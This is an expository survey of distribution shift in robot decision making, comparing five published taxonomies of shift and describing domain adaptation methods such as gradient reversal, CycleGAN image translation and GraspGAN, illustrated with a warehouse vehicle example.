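# Types of distribution shift in robot decision making and the methods that address them

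## How a robot learns to decide and what distribution shift means

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a robot's training data and the conditions the robot meets in use. A "distribution" describes which data occur and how often. Many robots now use machine learning to interpret camera images, to predict how people and vehicles around them will move, or to choose actions directly. These learned components tend to work well on data that resemble their training data and less well on other data. Paudel (2022) surveyed methods for handling this problem in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, and pointed to robots trained in simulation as an increasingly common case. These robots perform better in the simulator than in the real world, a difference called the reality gap. Such failures can be more dangerous in a robot than in an image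 classifier that only produces labels, because the robot may hit something.

### The decision problem

*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an automated vehicle that has to drive to a destination in a warehouse without hitting anything. After deployment, it meets hazards that its training left out. Workers step into its path, somebody moves the racks, a sensor becomes noisy, or the vehicle starts from an unusual spot. A network trained end to end, to map sensor readings directly to actions, returns an action in all of these cases, however little they resemble its training.

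Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each moment the warehouse is in some state *s*, which includes the vehicle's position and speed and the positions of racks and people. The vehicle takes an action *a*, such as a steering and speed command. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each possible next state s′. For example, after the same braking command, the vehicle stops sooner on dry concrete than on a wet floor. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, perhaps +100 for arrival, −1,000 for a collision and −1 for every second on the way. A starting distribution describes where runs begin, and each complete run is called an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

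The designer chooses how finely to divide the task into actions. Actions can range from the torque on a motor to a high-level task decision (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025), so "turn the left wheel a little faster" and "take aisle four" can both be actions for the same vehicle.

The vehicle never receives the full state, only an observation *o*, such as a camera image. For example, a worker behind a rack is part of the state but doesn't appear in the image. An MDP with this limitation is called "partially observable".

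A policy, written π(a | s) or π(a | o), is the rule that maps what the vehicle observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. A good policy achieves a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

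### Two ways to train a policy

In imitation learning, a person drives the vehicle and the policy learns to copy them. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, records pairs of observations and actions and adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log π(a | o) over the recording, which raises the probability of the driver's actions. Nobody has to write a reward function. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes this as a move from maximising reward to replicating an expert. The policy also copies the driver's mistakes, and it can learn to rely on the wrong cue, a failure that *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists as causal confusion. For example, if the driver always slowed down at crossings that had yellow tape on the floor, the network may learn to brake for the tape and not for the people. Low error on the recording is also weak evidence of good driving.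 *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) cites robomimic, a comparison of six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, in which low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee that the robot completed the task.

Reinforcement learning replaces the driver with trial and error, usually in a simulator. Many of its algorithms estimate a value V(s), the return that the vehicle can expect from state *s* onward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive the condition that the best possible values V* must satisfy:

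V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. Given V*, the rewards and the transition probabilities, a robot can find the best action in each state by looking one step ahead. In practice the transition probabilities are rarely available, so "model-free" methods estimate values from experience, for instance by averaging the returns of all episodes that passed through a state. In either case, the optimal policy depends on the transition probabilities and the reward, so it is optimal only for the ones that held in training. A vehicle that learned its braking point on dry concrete will brake too late on a wet floor. Engineers sometimes infer the reward from human demonstrations or corrections, and the learned reward then depends on the training conditions too. *GIFT* (2026) observes that standard reward learning assumes that training and test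 trajectories come from one distribution, and that a learned reward may respond unpredictably to objects that the demonstrations never included.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The standard vocabulary for shift comes from supervised learning, where a model predicts an answer *y* from an input *x*. For the vehicle's person detector, *x* is a camera image and *y* is whether a person stands in the way. Training can only lower the average error on the examples at hand (the empirical risk), while the engineer cares about the expected error in use (the true risk). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the empirical risk approaches the true risk as examples accumulate, provided that training and test data follow the same joint distribution p(x, y). This no longer holds when the distributions differ, so collecting more images from the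 old warehouse only improves the estimate of the detector's error in that warehouse.

The joint distribution p(x, y) factors as either p(y | x) p(x) or p(x | y) p(y). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) used these factors to define the types of shift, after finding that researchers used different names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts.

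**Covariate shift** means that p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The warehouse equivalent is a new night shift under dimmer lamps. The images look different, but the right answer for any given image is still the same.

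**Label shift** means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues' example is a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. In the warehouse, the company hires extra staff before Christmas, so people appear more often but look the same as before. No single image is strange, but the chance that an ambiguous image shows a person changes. Suppose a blurry image is 50 times as likely to arise when a person is present as when nobody is. If 1% of all images contain a person, Bayes' rule puts the chance that this one does at 34%. If 10% do, the chance is 85%. A detector that still assumes the old frequency will underestimate this chance and report people too rarely.

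**Concept shift** means that the relation between *x* and *y*, p(y | x), changes while p(x) stays the same. A slowly degrading actuator can make the drone's learned model of its motion dangerously wrong. Worn brakes cause the same problem for the vehicle if *x* is the speed and brake command and *y* is the stopping distance.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie these definitions to the direction of cause. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which *x* causes *y*, and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, for problems in which *y* causes *x*. Camera images fit this scheme badly, because the person causes the pixels, yet the change from day to night is usually called covariate shift. According to the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the covariate-shift assumption holds in either causal direction if the input fully determines the label. It is reasonable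 to assume that a clear image determines the label, but less so for an image too dark to read.

Researchers still use the term "concept shift" loosely. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require p(x) to stay fixed, whereas Tamang and colleagues allow it to change and also count cases where new classes appear. A claim that a method "handles concept shift" therefore means little until the reader knows which definition the method's developers used.

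Some assumption about what stays fixed is unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which the inputs keep their distribution but every label flips, so that all cats become dogs. No one could detect this change from the unlabelled inputs alone. Worn brakes are a milder example. The camera images look the same as before, and the fault can be detected only by measuring how far the vehicle rolls when it brakes.

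### How the error rate can rise when the detector stays the same

A shift can also occur when familiar conditions appear in new proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, treats the data as a mixture of domains, each with a fixed distribution and its own weight. It calls a change in only the weights a subpopulation shift. The overall error is then the weighted average of the errors in each domain.

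Suppose the person detector errs on 1% of day images and on 20% of night images. With 90% day images, its error is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9%.

The warehouse then moves to round-the-clock operation, and half the images come from the night:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 0.5% + 10% = 10.5%.

The error has more than tripled, although the detector is exactly as good on each kind of image as before. Night images made up a tenth of the original data but already produced more than two thirds of the errors, and the average error of 2.9% hid this. For this reason, Koh and colleagues typically judge a model under subpopulation shift by its worst domain.

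By the same arithmetic, a shift can be harmless or even helpful. If the warehouse stopped working at night, the error would fall to 1%. Harmless shifts also occur in real data. Koh and colleagues trained models to name the kinds of object in images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and found no substantial drop in performance across changes of weather, time of day and location. Earlier work had found that such changes did reduce performance on harder tasks on the same dataset, such as locating or outlining each object. How much a shift harms performance seems to depend on the task at least as much as on how different the images look.

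### Whether the data changed and whether to trust the model

Whether the distribution has changed is a different question from whether a model can be trusted on a given input, though engineers often conflate the two. The first concerns whole populations of data, while the second can arise over a single image. Sinha and colleagues separate these questions and use the term "functional uncertainty" for doubt about where a particular model is competent.

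A model can fail on a rare input even without distribution shift. Suppose one warehouse image in 100,000 shows a worker carrying a long pipe at the height of the vehicle's sensors, both in training and in use. A training set of 50,000 independently sampled images has a 61% chance of containing no such image, while a fleet that processes a million images will encounter about ten. Because the two distributions are identical, a perfect test for distribution shift would detect none, yet the detector may miss the pipe every time. The problem is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data and which more data could reduce. The BDD100K result is the reverse case, in which the data shifted but the models still worked.

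How far a prediction can be trusted also depends on what the robot does with it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that competence can be measured in a way specific to the task, such as by how well a drone lands. An error of 20 centimetres in the estimated distance to a box matters a great deal in a doorway but hardly at all across an empty hall.

### Why these definitions are too static for a robot

Covariate, label and concept shift all describe a difference between two fixed sources of data, and the usual theory also assumes that examples are drawn independently. Sinha and colleagues stress that examples within an episode are not independent. Suppose a detector misses a person in 20% of night-time images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five consecutive frames only about once in 3,000 times. But the frames share the same darkness and nearly the same view, so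 whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next four.

The more basic difficulty is that the robot helps produce its own inputs. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot's sensor data as shaped by its actions as it moves. If the cloned policy takes a corner slightly too wide, the vehicle ends up closer to a rack than the human driver ever went, and its camera captures a view that is not in the recording. The next action is then likely to be worse, so errors can compound even though the racks, lamps and floor have not changed. Wibowo and colleagues warn against reading such a mismatch as a change in the environment, because the policy and the environment together determine which states the robot visits. Koh and colleagues restrict their benchmark to cases where the data do not depend on the model, so it does not cover this situation.

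A robot's policy partly determines p(x), so a new policy changes p(x) even if the building stays the same. The pair of *x* and *y* also doesn't represent the action, the next state and the reward separately, though each can go wrong in its own way. Wibowo and colleagues instead split a single step of interaction into five components, each of which can change.

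## How researchers classify distribution shift

Researchers have proposed five classifications for this problem, the most detailed of which includes Wibowo and colleagues' five components. Some classifications sort the shifts themselves, while others sort the methods that deal with a shift or the moments at which it causes trouble. An engineer who knows that the warehouse vehicle's brakes have worn can't tell which method would help from a list that groups methods by when they run.

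### Sorting by method or by timescale

Paudel divides methods into online ones, which run during deployment, and offline ones, which are applied before it. Online methods include runtime monitors, which check the robot's learned parts and raise an alarm when these may be unreliable, and bandit methods, which choose among several models by trying them out. Bandit methods are named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to find the best one by playing. For the warehouse vehicle, each machine might be a model trained for a different kind of building, and the payout is how well the vehicle drives with that model. Offline methods include domain adaptation, which adds some data from the deployment conditions to the training data, and domain randomization, which trains the robot across many varied simulated conditions in the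 hope that the real ones fall within their range.

This scheme makes it easy to see what each method requires. Domain adaptation needs data from the new building in advance, and randomization usually needs a simulator. But Paudel describes the shifts themselves only as visual or structural differences. New racks are presumably structural, while worn brakes don't fit either category well. A single class can also include methods for different kinds of shift. Some of the randomization work that Paudel covers varies textures and lighting, and some varies mass and friction. Training under varied lighting doesn't teach a vehicle to brake earlier on a wet floor.

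Sinha and colleagues classify distribution shift by timescale, using a delivery drone and a household robot as examples. The shortest timescale is a single decision, where an error matters if it affects what the robot does next. A fast drone that fails to detect a nearby tree in one image may have no time to correct the mistake, but failing to detect a distant bird probably does no harm.

The inputs within an episode share conditions such as weather. A training set mixes images from many trips in all weathers, but a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip, so its data differ from the training mix even when nothing unusual has happened. Engineers then need to distinguish lasting errors from sporadic ones and work out how many missed detections in a row would cause a failure.

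The longest timescale is the data lifecycle, in which a company repeatedly deploys, evaluates and retrains its robots. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns ten tasks. Its developers maximise average performance, which sacrifices floor sweeping for larger gains in loading dishwashers. Some customers ask for sweeping more often than for dishes, so the robot does badly for them despite its high average in the lab. The company also has to decide which data to keep, because a small drone, for example, can't store everything it records.

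Timescales are useful for dividing up the work, because building a monitor that must react within a single image is different from planning retraining. They are less useful for identifying the shift, because one cause can appear on all three timescales. For example, darkness can make the drone miss one tree or most of the trees on a flight, and the images from that flight may be the ones its developers need for retraining.

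### Sorting by what the robot receives and what it must do

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort the shifts themselves. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen, covers robot arms that take camera images and a written instruction, and they used it to plan more than 1,600 robot trials. In their notation, a task τ consists of a distribution of initial states p_τ(s₀), an instruction l_τ and a success function R_τ, which marks a run as a success or a failure. They begin with a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and change something about it to obtain a new task τ_P. Three tests then classify the change:

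- It is visual if the distribution of the first images differs, so that p_τ(o₀) ≠ p_τP(o₀).
- It is semantic if the instruction differs, so that l_τ ≠ l_τP.
- It is behavioural if an expert policy, one that succeeds at the task, would have to change its distribution of actions.

A change can pass more than one test, which gives seven possible combinations. Within these, Gao and colleagues distinguish 22 finer "axes".

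| What changes | Number of axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 4 | Lighting, colour of the table, position of the camera |
| Semantic only | 5 | "The orange object" in place of "carrot" |
| Behavioural only | 2 | Mass of an object, friction of a surface |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | Position of an object, height of the table, a new robot arm |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | "In sink" in place of "on plate" |
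| Visual and semantic | 1 | A purple cup turns blue, and the instruction names the new colour |
| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

The behavioural test is the most useful part of the scheme. A new tablecloth and a higher table both alter the image, but only the higher table requires the arm to move differently, so a policy can safely ignore only the tablecloth. The test also identifies changes that no single image can reveal. For example, a full box can look exactly like an empty one, and the robot can detect the difference only by lifting the box.

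The seven categories are exhaustive for policies that take images and instructions and produce actions, but the 22 axes are not, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the axes subjectively. A robot with a sense of touch would need a fourth test, which would raise the number of categories to 15. The classification also depends on how the base task is worded. If the instruction is "pick up the purple cup", repainting the cup blue means the instruction must change too, so the shift is both visual and semantic. If the instruction is just "pick up the cup", repainting it is a purely visual shift.

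To keep their tests clean, Gao and colleagues mostly study single changes in short tasks. They also don't measure the size of a change, so a slightly dimmer lamp and near-darkness fall in the same class. Because the behavioural test is based on what an expert would do, the scheme has no class for faults in the robot's own policy, and none of the three tests detects a policy that gets worse while the task stays the same.

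### Sorting by part of the decision process

Haider and colleagues instead classify shifts by which part of the Markov decision process has changed. They chose this approach because existing concepts such as robustness, domain adaptation and out-of-distribution detection gave no clear boundaries when they applied these concepts to safety-critical problems. They divide the process into five elements: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the reward function R, the transition probabilities P and the distribution of starting states μ₀.

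For the warehouse vehicle, Haider and colleagues trace seven hazards to these elements. Other robots and workers who interact with the vehicle each affect two elements. A changed layout, multiple goals, an unusual starting position and noisy sensors each affect one. A vehicle malfunction affects one, with a second in brackets. Because no hazard affects more than two elements, a safety engineer can study each hazard largely by itself, for example by changing the starting position while keeping the racks, goals and brakes the same.

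They also distinguish the situations the vehicle could have met in training from the states it actually explored. A corner of the training warehouse that the vehicle never entered is unfamiliar to it, even though nothing there has changed. They present the classification as a way to describe disturbances that helps people design safer systems, and they treat detecting a disturbance and responding to it as separate problems.

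The five elements leave out the policy and how a state turns into an observation. Noisy sensors therefore have to go under an element meant for something else, and a fault in how the vehicle computes its actions can't be classified unless it also changes one of the five elements. Wibowo and colleagues include both the policy and the step from state to observation.

They start from the order of events in a single step. The world is in state *s*, the robot receives observation *o*, it selects action *a*, the world moves to state *s′*, and a reward *r* follows. The chain rule of probability allows anyone to write the joint distribution of these five quantities as

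p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, o, a) p(r | s, o, a, s′).

Two assumptions shorten this. By the Markov property, *o* drops out of the fourth factor: where the vehicle comes to rest depends on its speed, its brakes and the floor, and the camera image adds nothing once these are known. The reward likewise depends on the state, the action and the next state, and not on the image. This leaves

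p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′).

Each factor corresponds to a component that can change separately:

- **Initial state, p(s₀).** The vehicle starts in a different bay, or the racks stand elsewhere. This component matters only when an episode begins, because the dynamics produce every later state.
- **Observation mechanism, p(o | s).** Somebody knocks the camera, and the same scene now produces a different image.
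- **Policy implementation, p(a | s, o).** The vehicle runs the same policy on a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers.
- **Transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a).** The same braking command stops the vehicle later.
- **Reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′).** The company starts to penalise delays more heavily than before.

Policy implementation is the least familiar of these. Wibowo and colleagues write the policy as π_θ,I, where θ stands for its learned parameters and I for the conditions under which the robot runs it. A policy-implementation shift occurs when I changes in a way that alters the probabilities of the actions:

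π_θ,I_pre(a | s, o) ≠ π_θ,I_post(a | s, o).

Possible causes of a shift in p(a | s, o) include quantization (storing numbers with less precision), pruning (removing parts of the network) and different hardware. Suppose the network gives "brake" a score of 0.52 and "continue" a score of 0.49. Rounded to one decimal place, both become 0.5, and whether the vehicle brakes depends on how the software breaks ties. The *s* in p(a | s, o) means that the factorization allows the action to depend on the state, but it doesn't imply that the robot can see the full state.

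This scheme does not count changes to θ through learning as a shift, though they also alter which action follows a given image. It separates the policy that engineers want to test from the machinery that runs it.

Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a difference in the mechanisms that generate the data. If obstacles move by one cell at every step under a fixed rule, the robot's observations keep changing but no shift occurs. If the obstacles start to move by two cells, the dynamics have shifted. The changed mechanism also has to affect situations that occur, so worn brakes don't change the joint distribution for a vehicle that never brakes.

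The second half of the classification concerns timing. In the "OOD" regime, the change occurs between training and use, as when a company trains a vehicle on dry concrete and then uses it on a wet floor. In the "non-stationary" regime, the change occurs while the robot is interacting with its surroundings, as when its brakes wear down over several months. A combined regime includes both kinds of change. A full description of a shift names the regime and every component that changed. One or more of the five components can change in 31 combinations, so the three regimes give 93 possible descriptions, ignoring the size of the change.

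Most experiments cover very few of these. Wibowo and colleagues classified the test conditions of eleven published studies and found none that changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. They chose these studies as illustrations, so such tests may exist elsewhere in the literature. Still, the result shows that a phrase like "robust to distribution shift" tells readers little unless the experimenters list what they changed.

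### Two changes that leave the images the same

The joint distribution can change even when the robot's observations keep exactly the same distribution. In Wibowo and colleagues' example, a robot begins 70% of its runs on the left and the rest on the right, and its camera at first reports the side correctly. Then two things change. The robot begins only 30% of its runs on the left, and the camera now produces a mirrored image, so that each side looks like the other. Applied to a vehicle in an aisle, the probabilities are:

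| Situation at the start | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on the left, image shows left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Vehicle on the left, image shows right | 0 | 0.3 |
| Vehicle on the right, image shows left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle on the right, image shows right | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Image shows left, in total** | **0.7** | **0.7** |

Suppose that, to return the vehicle to the middle of the aisle, the policy steers right when the image shows the vehicle on the left and left when the image shows it on the right. Its first action was always correct before the change and is always wrong afterwards, but a monitor that only counted how often each image appeared would detect no difference. Researchers in supervised learning call this a concept shift.

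The vehicle can detect the fault once it moves, because when it steers right, the image shows it drifting left. A monitor that compares commands with their visible results could therefore catch this fault, which a monitor of single images can't detect.

Wibowo and colleagues argue that changes can appear to cancel only when part of the interaction is hidden. Altering the camera cannot restore how often the vehicle starts on the left, so recording true positions alongside the images will reveal that something has changed. True positions are easy to record in a simulator, but a deployed robot often has only its own sensor readings and commands. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify the changed component from these. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) addresses a closely related problem. It defines what it means to find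 the root cause when a fault makes a trained policy fail, and provides a set of test environments for comparing diagnosis algorithms.

### Six events in five classifications

The table applies all five classifications to six events in the warehouse. Where the original papers do not discuss an event, the entry follows from their definitions.

| Event | Paudel | Haider and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues | Gao and colleagues (★-Gen) | Wibowo and colleagues |
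|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | Visual | No exact element; S is closest | Episode, as errors persist through a run | Visual | Initial state, if the light is constant during a run |
| Moved camera | Visual | No exact element; S is closest | Episode | Visual | Observation mechanism |
| Worn brakes | Neither word fits | P | Data lifecycle, if wear is gradual | Behavioural | Transition dynamics |
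| New shelf layout | Structural | S, P or μ₀, depending on what the state includes | Episode | Visual, and behavioural if the route changes | Initial state |
| New instruction | Neither word fits | R, if the new goal changes the reward | Data lifecycle, if the mix of tasks changes | Semantic, and behavioural if the required action changes | Initial state if the state includes the goal, otherwise reward |
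| Quantized policy | Neither word fits | None | No particular timescale | None | Policy implementation |

The entries for Sinha and colleagues give the timescale on which each event is easiest to notice. Their scheme separates these events poorly because any of the six could also spoil a single decision, but it was not meant to separate them.

Only Wibowo and colleagues treat quantization as its own class. The other classifications cover changes outside the policy, in the world, the images or the instruction, so a team that used one of them as a pre-release checklist could install a quantized policy without retesting it.

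The rows for dim light and a new shelf layout are harder to accept. Wibowo and colleagues classify both as shifts in the initial state, although a vehicle can still drive its old route in dim light but not if a rack blocks it. In the driving simulator CARLA, they likewise put new weather and lighting in the same category as new road layouts with roundabouts and tunnels. Gao and colleagues' behavioural test would separate these two changes, since a roundabout requires different steering and a low sun usually doesn't.

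### Cases that depend on the definition of state and action

How a lighting change is classified depends on what the researcher includes in the state. Wibowo and colleagues include the brightness of a lamp. Dim lamps therefore change the initial state but not p(o | s), because the camera works as before. If the light changes during the episode, it becomes part of the transition dynamics, so a flickering lamp is in the same class as worn brakes. A researcher who left the lamps out of the state would describe both cases as changes in the observation mechanism. ★-Gen classifies dim lamps as a visual change.

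★-Gen's classification also depends implicitly on what the state includes. Its formal definition of a task covers the initial states, the instruction and the success function, but not the camera or the physics, which belong to the surrounding environment. Changes in camera position or friction can therefore count as changes to the task only if the state includes them.

For someone choosing a method, the flickering lamp belongs with the dim one, because training on images with varied brightness might help with either but would not help with the brakes. Wibowo and colleagues recognise that a method need not target the source of the shift. One of their eleven studies changed the positions of holes in a maze, which is a shift in the initial state, and addressed it by changing how the robot processes its observations.

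Noise added to a policy's output raises a similar problem. Suppose the policy commands a speed of 1.0 metres per second, but random noise changes this to 1.1 before it reaches the wheels. Wibowo and colleagues use *a* for the action before the noise, so the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state, and they count the noise as a change in dynamics. Under this convention, the same rounding is a policy-implementation shift if it happens inside the policy network but a dynamics shift if it happens inside the motor controller. If *a* instead meant the command that reached the wheels, the noise would belong to p(a | s, o), along with quantization. Either convention works if engineers state what they count as part of the policy and what they count as part of the environment.

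The most important disagreement is about states the robot reaches through its own behaviour. Wibowo and colleagues do not count a difference in visited states as a distribution shift if it comes only from changes in θ. They apply this even to the difference between the states in a fixed training dataset and those visited by a policy learned from it. Much of robot learning counts these differences as distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues describe the shift between the policy that collected the data and the policy in use as a core framework for studying imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset without further trial and error.

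In their drone example, engineers first fly the drone with a slow, cautious policy and use the recordings to learn models of how others nearby react to it. When the drone then uses these models to fly aggressively, it gets into situations that the recordings don't contain, and its predictions become dangerously inaccurate. No mechanism in the world has changed, since the others would have reacted to a fast drone in the same way when the recordings were made.

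Wibowo and colleagues have a good reason for their rule, because without it every update of a learning robot would count as a shift, since a robot that improves goes to different places. But the drone still fails because its models receive inputs that their training data did not represent. One convention compares mechanisms and the other compares data, and both can be applied consistently. Wibowo and colleagues list the gap between a dataset and a learned policy's behaviour as future work.

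### Five types of shift

The following sections divide distribution shift into five types, based on what an engineer would have to correct. The behavioural test comes from ★-Gen, and the policy-implementation component comes from Wibowo and colleagues. Policy-induced shift is a separate type.

| Type | What changes | Counterpart in ★-Gen | Counterpart in the five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual shift | The images, while the correct action stays the same | Visual only | Observation mechanism, and changes in the scene that affect only its appearance |
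| Dynamics shift | What happens when the robot takes the same action in the same state | Behavioural only | Transition dynamics, apart from moving lights and backgrounds |
| Task shift | The objects, layout, instruction or reward | Most of the semantic and mixed categories | Reward mechanism, and the remaining changes in the initial state |
| Policy-induced shift | The states that the robot's own actions lead it into | None | None |
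| Policy-implementation shift | How the robot executes a trained policy | None | Policy implementation |

This division is somewhat less precise than the factorization. Task shift in particular is a broad class that includes both a moved rack and a reworded instruction. The advantage is that dim and flickering lamps fall in the same class, separate from the brakes and the racks.

Real events often involve more than one type of shift. A wet floor causes a visual shift because it reflects the lamps, and a dynamics shift because it lengthens the stopping distance. A policy that has learned to ignore reflections will still brake too late. A new robot arm looks different in the camera image and also moves differently in response to the same command. The types don't describe when a shift occurs, so Wibowo and colleagues' regimes remain useful alongside them. A test on the day of delivery can detect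 a wet floor but not brake wear that develops over the following year.

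## Changes in what the robot sees

A visual shift, such as fresh paint on the warehouse walls, changes the images but not the correct action. An expert driver who knew exactly where everything was would steer and brake as before.

### A changed scene and a changed camera

Dim lighting and a knocked camera pose different problems for a network. Dim lighting changes how the scene looks, but a box in the middle of the image is still straight ahead. A knock to the camera changes where everything appears in the image. If the knock turns the camera 5 degrees to the left, a box in the middle of the image is 5 degrees to the left of the vehicle's path, or about 35 centimetres to the side at a distance of four metres. The vehicle should still do the same thing in the same situation, but the correct action for a given image has changed.

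A network can cope with a change in lighting by ignoring brightness. To cope with a change in camera angle, it has to infer the new angle, perhaps from a part of the vehicle visible in the image.

### Matching features between two domains

For domain adaptation, engineers typically have labelled images from the old conditions (the source domain) and only unlabelled images from the new ones (the target domain). Unlabelled images are easy to collect by carrying a camera through the new building, but labelling them by hand is slow. *GeneSIS-RT* (Stein and Roy, 2017) reports that labelling every part of a single image can take up to 20 minutes.

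Adversarial adaptation divides the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a task head, which turns the features into an answer. Engineers add a discriminator, a small network that estimates from the features which domain an image came from. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Pass images from both domains through the encoder.
2. Compute the task error on the source images, the only ones with labels, and adjust the encoder and task head to reduce it.
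3. Compute the discriminator's error in naming the domain, and adjust the discriminator to reduce it.
4. Pass the gradient of that second error back to the encoder with its sign reversed.

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases the error, and training normally moves the other way. With the sign reversed, the encoder changes so as to make the discriminator worse. The encoder therefore minimises

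L_task − λ L_domain,

where λ sets the weight of the domain error, while the discriminator minimises L_domain. If this works, the features no longer reveal the domain, and the task head receives familiar features even from unfamiliar images. The engineers can then discard the discriminator, so adaptation doesn't slow the robot down.

*Domain Adaptation for Outdoor Robot Traversability Estimation from RGB data* (Palazzo, Guastella and colleagues, 2020) applies gradient reversal to a tracked outdoor robot. The network divides each image into nine vertical strips and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far up each strip the robot could drive before meeting an obstacle. A network trained with labels only from off-road driving had an average error of 0.449 on roads, and adding unlabelled road images reduced this to 0.291. Adapting from road to off-road reduced the error from 0.413 to 0.249.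 Networks trained on labelled images from the conditions they were tested in reached 0.075 on roads and 0.110 off-road, so adaptation closed roughly half of the gap.

An average error doesn't show whether the robot stops too early or drives into something, and domain adaptation alone doesn't favor the safer mistake. Palazzo and colleagues therefore changed the task error to penalize overestimating the free distance 2.5 times as much as underestimating it by the same amount. In a test with labels from both kinds of terrain, this raised the average error from 0.049 to 0.084 but made the predictions more cautious.

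The size of the visual change matters a great deal. Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *Addressing Appearance Change in Outdoor Robotics with Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, trained a network to recognise which of 20 places along a driving route an image showed:

| Change | Without adaptation | With adaptation | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast to sunny | 68.0% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
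| Day to night | 26.8% | 30.2% | 90.4% |

Adaptation recovered most of the performance lost in sunshine but almost none of the performance lost in darkness. The 3.4-point gain at night is smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. Night images contain enough information for recognition, since a network trained with night labels recognised nine in ten.

Adversarial training is also hard to control. When the discriminator becomes nearly perfect, the reversed gradient becomes very small and the encoder stops improving. Wulfmeier and colleagues got better results with a "confusion loss", which trains the encoder to make the discriminator predict the wrong domain. This loss reached 82.0% on sunny images, against 76.3% for the best gradient reversal setting. With too much weight on the domain error, gradient reversal could fall to 5%, the level of random guessing. A follow-up, *Incremental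 Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments* (2017), adapted the network in small steps as the light changed, which produced cleaner obstacle boundaries than adapting to the final conditions all at once.

### Translating simulated images

Another form of domain adaptation changes the images themselves. A simulator can produce millions of perfectly labeled images, but the images look artificial. A generator network makes them more realistic, while a discriminator network learns to distinguish its output from real photographs. Engineers then train the robot on the resulting images with the simulator's original labels.

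This fails if the generator G moves objects. If it shifts a box by half a metre to make the image look more natural, the label for the box's position becomes wrong. Stein and Roy used CycleGAN, which trains a second generator, G_back, to translate realistic images back into simulated ones. The cycle loss, the average of |i − G_back(G(i))| over all pixels of the simulated images *i*, penalises any difference between the original image and the one that results from the round trip. If G erased a pillar, it would be hard for G_back to restore it, and the missing pillar would increase the loss.

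Stein and Roy carried a camera through a real warehouse to collect about 40,000 unlabelled images. They trained two networks to label each pixel as floor, pillar, clutter and so on, one using raw simulated images and the other using simulated images translated to look like the real ones. On a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, where 100 is perfect, the first network scored 52.7 on real images and the second scored 77.4. A quadcopter with a collision predictor trained on translated images then made 15 flights through the warehouse, over 250 metres in total, without a crash. It flew cautiously, choosing only manoeuvres with a predicted collision probability below 5%.

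A collision predictor trained on real images did slightly better than one trained on translated images when the test images came from the same day as the real training images. The predictor trained on translated images did better on images from a different day, under slightly different light, so real data from one day can also be a narrow sample.

*Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) tested translation on robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. Its method, GraspGAN, keeps objects in place by penalising large changes to the pixels and by making the generator also output a map of the arm, the tray and the objects. Without any labelled real grasps, a network trained on raw simulated images succeeded in 23.5% of real attempts, and one trained on GraspGAN's images succeeded in 63.4%. A network trained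 with about 940,000 labelled real samples did about as well, at 62.8%. Each figure comes from 612 grasps, so chance could move it by about four points either way, far too little to explain the gain over raw simulation.

GraspGAN needed about nine million unlabelled real images, which earlier grasping systems had collected. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018) avoids this requirement by training a network, entirely in simulation, to turn images with random colours and textures into a plain, standard rendering. The network is then meant to convert a real photograph in the same way, as if it were another random variation.

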